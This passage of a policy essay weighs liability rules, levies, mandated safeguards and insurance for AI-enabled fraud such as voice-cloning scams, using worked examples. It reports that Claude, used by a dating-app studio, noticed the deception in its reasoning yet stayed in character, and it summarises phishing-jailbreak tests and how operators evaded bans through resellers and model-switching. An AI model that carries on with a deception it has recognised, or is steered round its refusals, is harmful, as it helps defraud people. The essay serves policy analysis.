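The share also depends on how often victims can trace a fraud to the right company. If the law made the company repay in full every loss traced to it, but victims traced only one fraud in 50, *s* would be 2%. Economists usually propose multiplying the damages in successful cases, here by 50, but it is hard to imagine a court ordering a company to pay $450,000 for Helen's $9,000 loss.

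Customers sometimes give a company a reason to invest in safety even if the company is not liable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency suffers, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. The provider may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of that safety. In Tsoy's analysis, making the provider liable leads to similar results.

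Tsoy's model covers mistakes that hurt the provider's own customers. In a voice-cloning scam, the customer is the criminal, who will not pay extra for a service that blocks scams. Without liability, the provider therefore has even less reason to prevent fraud than to prevent bad travel advice.

### When criminals switch tools

Now suppose that 80% of the fraud blocked by the identity checks moves to other tools. In the table, the company is assumed to bear half of the losses from fraud committed with its own software.

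| | No fraud moves | 80% of blocked fraud moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud blocked at this company | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fraud that continues with other tools | $0 | $3.2 million |
| Total reduction in fraud | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Total reduction minus the cost of the checks | $3 million | -$0.2 million |
| Reduction in the company's own liability | $2 million | $2 million |

The company makes the checks in both cases because it owes nothing for fraud committed with somebody else's software. In the second case, it spends $1 million to reduce fraud by $0.8 million. Liability can therefore lead a company to take a precaution whether or not it is worth its cost.

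The checks in this example are worthwhile as long as less than 75% of the blocked fraud moves elsewhere. If the checks cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, they would be worthwhile even if 97% of the fraud moved.

A rule that covers every hosted service can also work better than checks by one company alone. Many of the criminals who leave one service will go to a competitor, which is harder if the competitor makes the same checks. If only 40% of the blocked fraud could move to tools outside the rule, each $1 million spent on checks would prevent $2.4 million of fraud.

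### Dividing one loss among several companies

A voice-cloning company is only one of the businesses that could have stopped Helen's payment. Each of them will tend to do too little to prevent fraud if it bears none of the loss or only a fixed share.

If Helen's bank, the receiving bank and the voice-cloning company each had to cover her whole $9,000 loss, they would pay $27,000 in total. If Helen kept all of it, she would gain $18,000 from the fraud, and some people would stage frauds to collect the money. The government could take the extra $18,000 instead, but the companies would still pay three times her loss, which might drive useful services out of business.

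A negligence rule avoids this because only careless businesses pay. If both banks did what the law required and the voice-cloning company did not, the company owes the full $9,000. Either bank would owe the same if it were the only careless one. Each business therefore risks owing the whole loss if it is careless, provided it expects the others to take care and someone to trace the fraud.

If all three take proper care and the fraud still succeeds, Helen bears the loss. To protect her, a legislature could combine the two approaches by making her bank refund her in every case and letting the bank recover the money from a careless company.

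### What AI companies already do

Some AI companies look for scammers among their users and close the scammers' accounts, even though the law rarely makes AI companies pay for fraud. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, reported cases involving a romance scam bot and services for creating synthetic identities. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described bans on networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

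A more recent case shows how much a company can miss by looking at one conversation at a time. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and sold users extra messages. It hired real people for video calls and used other companies' models for images and suggested replies.

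The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies.

Bans and identity checks can fail when criminals buy access through resellers, as this studio did. Anthropic describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. In a separate case involving biology research, a banned operator returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities.

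AI companies have reasons to act against misuse even when they aren't liable for it. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse. It also has a commercial interest in stopping resellers, because rival AI developers use similar networks to copy Claude's abilities. Companies probably also want to protect their reputations and persuade governments that stricter laws are unnecessary. These motives are much weaker for a small, little-known cloning service than for a well-known company.

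The published reports do not show how much fraud these measures prevent. OpenAI banned another Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned people losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total losses.

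OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That comparison is based on the company's internal data and counts uses rather than money saved or lost. One successful scam can cost more than a thousand checks of suspicious texts save, if the people checking would have ignored the texts anyway.

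An AI company can count the accounts it closes but usually cannot see whether a target paid, while a bank can see the payment but not the chat. To estimate a figure like the $4 million in the example, researchers would have to match closed accounts with fraud reports and find out where the banned users went. No company appears to have published such a study.

### What the phishing tests found

In 2025 Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, worked with Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older Americans who had volunteered for a study of email behaviour. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on a link (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). Five of the nine emails drew clicks, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

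The researchers did not send human-written emails for comparison, so the test cannot show whether AI made the volunteers easier to deceive. Volunteers who knew they were in a study may also have been unusually careful. Nobody lost money, and a click is several steps from a payment. One person who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam before his bank declined the transaction.

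In a separate part of the study, Heiding and Lermen asked six models for phishing messages. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the least likely to comply. The other four each complied with at least one of the four types of request at least 70% of the time. Some companies evidently could have had better safeguards in 2025, which would help a victim argue that those companies were careless. But a criminal refused by one model could have tried another.

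Three other experiments compared AI with people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) measured clicks on personalised emails in an experiment first reported in 2024. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) also measured clicks on personalised emails, at a university. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had participants chat for a week with both a human and an AI system posing as one, then recorded whether they did what each asked.

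| Experiment | Baseline | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% clicked in the control group | 54% clicked | 54% clicked |
| Czybik and colleagues, about 7,700 people | 3.9% clicked on generic emails | 24.2% clicked | 10.0% clicked |
| Gressel and colleagues, 22 people | None | 18% complied | 46% complied |

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI is more persuasive than a person. In the largest, AI was much less persuasive. The smallest had the opposite result, but its 22 participants are too few to be conclusive.

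The evidence that AI makes fraud cheaper is stronger. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents on each personalised email, so each click cost about 30 cents at a 10% click rate. A person who researched each target by hand would get more clicks per email but could send far fewer emails.

Labour is also a large part of the cost of romance scams. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations, most of them workers forced by traffickers to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust, mostly through routine chat. Even if AI companies blocked scammers completely, some fraud would continue because some operations would go back to using more forced labour.

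### Whether open-weight models defeat the rule

Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models running on their own computers, so no hosted AI company could have refused their requests or closed their account. The recipients of the emails had already had security training, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the lead author's research institute, BIFOLD. People without that training might have clicked more often.

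A rule that covers only hosted services would probably do little to reduce fraud that uses short, personalised emails. It may also do little about voice cloning, since criminals can already copy a voice with free software on their own computers. Some criminals would still prefer a website that needs no technical skill, but one skilled person could set up the free software for many others.

The dating-app case suggests that open-weight models are not a perfect substitute for proprietary ones in every scam. The studio bought access to Claude through resellers and replaced banned accounts, although it could have run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It may have found Claude more convincing, or it may have wanted to avoid the cost of running a model that could handle more than two million messages in two weeks. In either case, losing access would have left it with a less convincing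 model or higher costs.

Criminals also move between hosted services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation. In the biology case, the operator's software automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A rule covering all hosted services would make such switching harder, but would not affect a criminal who had already downloaded a model.

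Extending liability to publishers of open-weight models would close only part of that gap, because users can remove many safeguards. A publisher that had to pay for every fraud committed with its models might stop releasing models that researchers and small businesses use, while criminals kept using those already released.

The share of fraud that would move to other tools is probably the most important unknown in this debate, and no study appears to have measured it. Until one does, the case for requiring hosted services to take cheap precautions is much stronger than the case for requiring expensive ones.

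### Comparing the proposals

The next table shows what a company would expect to pay each year if it skipped the $1 million identity checks. The figures exclude any fraud that moves elsewhere. All the assumptions are invented, and different ones could reverse the answers.

| Proposal | Assumption | Expected cost of skipping the checks | Would the company make them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or strict liability | Victims trace one fraud in 50 | $80,000 | No |
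| Bank recourse | Banks trace one fraud in three and recover the whole loss | $1.33 million | Yes |
| Flat levy | The company pays 10% of an industry fund | $400,000 | No |
| Mandatory safeguards | A 50% chance of inspection and a $3 million fine | $1.5 million | Yes |

### Negligence or strict liability

Tort liability is already the default way of governing the most advanced AI in the United States, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A legislature could make negligence claims easier by stating that AI companies owe a duty to fraud victims and that stolen money counts as a harm. The best argument for such a law is that a careful company would owe nothing. A court could also account for fraud that moves elsewhere and decide that a company need not spend $1 million to reduce total fraud by $0.8 million.

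The main difficulty is that judges would have to decide what care a fast-changing product requires. A court has to weigh the burden of adding the missing safeguard against the fraud it would have prevented. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to argue instead that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument makes the wrong comparison, because a safeguard may take away little of a product's usefulness. A consent check on a voice-cloning service, for example, would leave nearly all of the service's usefulness intact.

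The same paper discusses the defence that a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards breaks the link between the developer and the harm. It argues that courts should accept this defence only when the user's method was sophisticated. Otherwise, a company could escape liability because its safeguards were easy to defeat.

Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. The court would not have to judge its safeguards, and the developer, which knows its product best, would choose the precautions. It would also have a reason to consider whether to offer a risky service at all. A negligence rule rarely provides that reason, because a developer that makes the required checks can sell as much voice cloning as it likes without being liable.

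However, a company held strictly liable would pay for frauds it could not have stopped, and would probably charge honest customers more. It could also save money by driving scammers to competitors. If victims needed the company's records to prove their claims, it might keep fewer of them. A legislature could require companies to keep records, but it would then be writing the kind of safeguard rules that strict liability was meant to avoid.

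Neither kind of liability would change much while victims can rarely identify the software used against them. In the example, the company would make the checks only if victims could trace at least one fraud in four to its software.

### Letting banks recover refunds

A bank is better placed than Helen to pursue an AI company. If it had refunded 500 customers $9,000 each, it would have $4.5 million at stake and could afford to hire investigators. By comparing cases, it could also notice that the same voice had called 20 people. Large firms seem to improve their controls when they expect to pay repeatedly, as Britain's receiving banks did once they had to share the cost of refunds.

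Lui and Miglionico propose combining shared liability with Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to avoid foreseeable harm to customers. They acknowledge that the duty is mainly a financial rule and may not suit deepfake scams.

Recourse against developers helps only where banks have to refund victims, and even a British bank may be unable to find out which software produced the voice on a phone call.

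Full recourse would also weaken the bank's reason to stop suspicious payments. If the bank could recover only half of each refund, it would still have some reason to stop them, but the AI company would bear only half of each traced loss. Banks would then have to trace half of all the frauds, instead of a quarter, before the company would spend the $1 million on checks.

A narrower rule could follow the EU's approach to online platforms and let banks recover only losses that occurred after they had warned the developer about a specific account. This would be fairer to developers and make claims easier to prove, but it would do little to stop criminals who open a new account every week.

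### A levy on AI companies

A compensation fund could pay victims without anyone having to identify the software used. If AI companies' American sales totaled $100 billion (an invented figure), a levy of about 0.9% would cover the $893 million of losses in 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI. Helen would get her money back much sooner than if she had to sue.

A flat levy gives each company little incentive to prevent fraud, because the company's bill depends mainly on its size. A company that pays 10% of the fund saves only $400,000 by preventing $4 million of fraud, and the other companies save the rest. A careless cloning service with small sales would pay almost nothing, as would a publisher that gives its models away.

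A levy has one advantage over ordinary liability if the fund also pays for fraud that moves to other tools, because a company then cannot reduce its bill much by driving scammers to a competitor. The government could charge companies more if their products failed safety tests, which would strengthen the incentive to make products safer but require regular testing of every product.

Someone would also have to decide which victims qualify for compensation. If victims had to prove that the criminal used AI, many would be unable to, and others would be tempted to claim without good reason that the caller had sounded synthetic. Without that requirement, AI companies would pay for frauds that did not involve their products.

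### Requiring safeguards

A regulator can test a voice-cloning service before anyone is defrauded. It can try to clone a voice without permission, as consumer groups have already done, and fine the company if the attempt succeeds. Because the rule would apply to all hosted services, a company that adopted better checks would not lose customers to a less careful rival. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases investment in safety, but a strict one reduces profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

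The rule would have to change as criminals found ways around it, and a company might do only what the regulator tests. Identity checks would inconvenience honest users and create stores of personal data that criminals could steal. The cost would fall most heavily on small companies.

Safeguards for general chatbots are harder to specify. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular content filters on romance-scam conversations, and the filters detected none of them because friendly messages look harmless. A company would have to analyse many private conversations to find patterns across accounts and over time, as Anthropic did with the dating apps.

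Mandatory safeguards are therefore the best of these proposals for hosted voice cloning. At least one company already requires the speaker to read a consent statement, and a regulator can easily test whether the check works. For chatbots, a duty to act on specific warnings from banks and platforms seems more practical than a duty to detect every scam.

### Whether AI companies can insure themselves

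If the law made AI companies pay fraud victims, they would probably try to insure against the cost. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. This cover was a small fraction of what its pending lawsuits might cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims. The lawsuits mostly concerned issues such as copyright, so they are weak evidence of what fraud claims would cost.

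EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data for predicting AI losses and fear that they could be extremely high. Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once, because a flaw in a popular model could help thousands of criminals in the same week. The insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers do not yet have enough capacity to cover AI providers or this kind of connected risk, according to The Stack.

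Exclusions could reduce the available cover further. Technology companies usually buy technology errors and omissions policies to cover claims over faulty products and services. Fenwick reports that some insurers refuse to cover AI outputs under these policies, while others add cover for specific AI risks. The generative AI exclusion in general liability policies would matter less to a company sued by a fraud victim, because those policies do not normally cover claims for stolen money alone.

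An insurer could easily apply an AI exclusion if Helen sued a voice-cloning company, since her whole claim would be that its AI produced the voice.

A large developer can set aside its own money to pay claims, or create a captive, which is an insurance company that it owns. OpenAI had considered a captive but had not set one up when The Stack reported on it. Paying its own claims would give a developer a strong reason to prevent them. But a start-up with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, however much its customers steal, so damages above $2 million give it no further reason to be careful.

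Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged more to developers with weak safeguards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should do more to manage AI risks instead of excluding them. Some are trying, including Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London that sells AI cover and helps businesses reduce their risks (Ross 2026). CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers. An AI company that sells to banks therefore already has a reason to satisfy an insurer. A website that sells voice clones to anonymous customers for a few dollars has no such reason, and an insurance requirement would affect it only if a regulator could find the company and shut it down.
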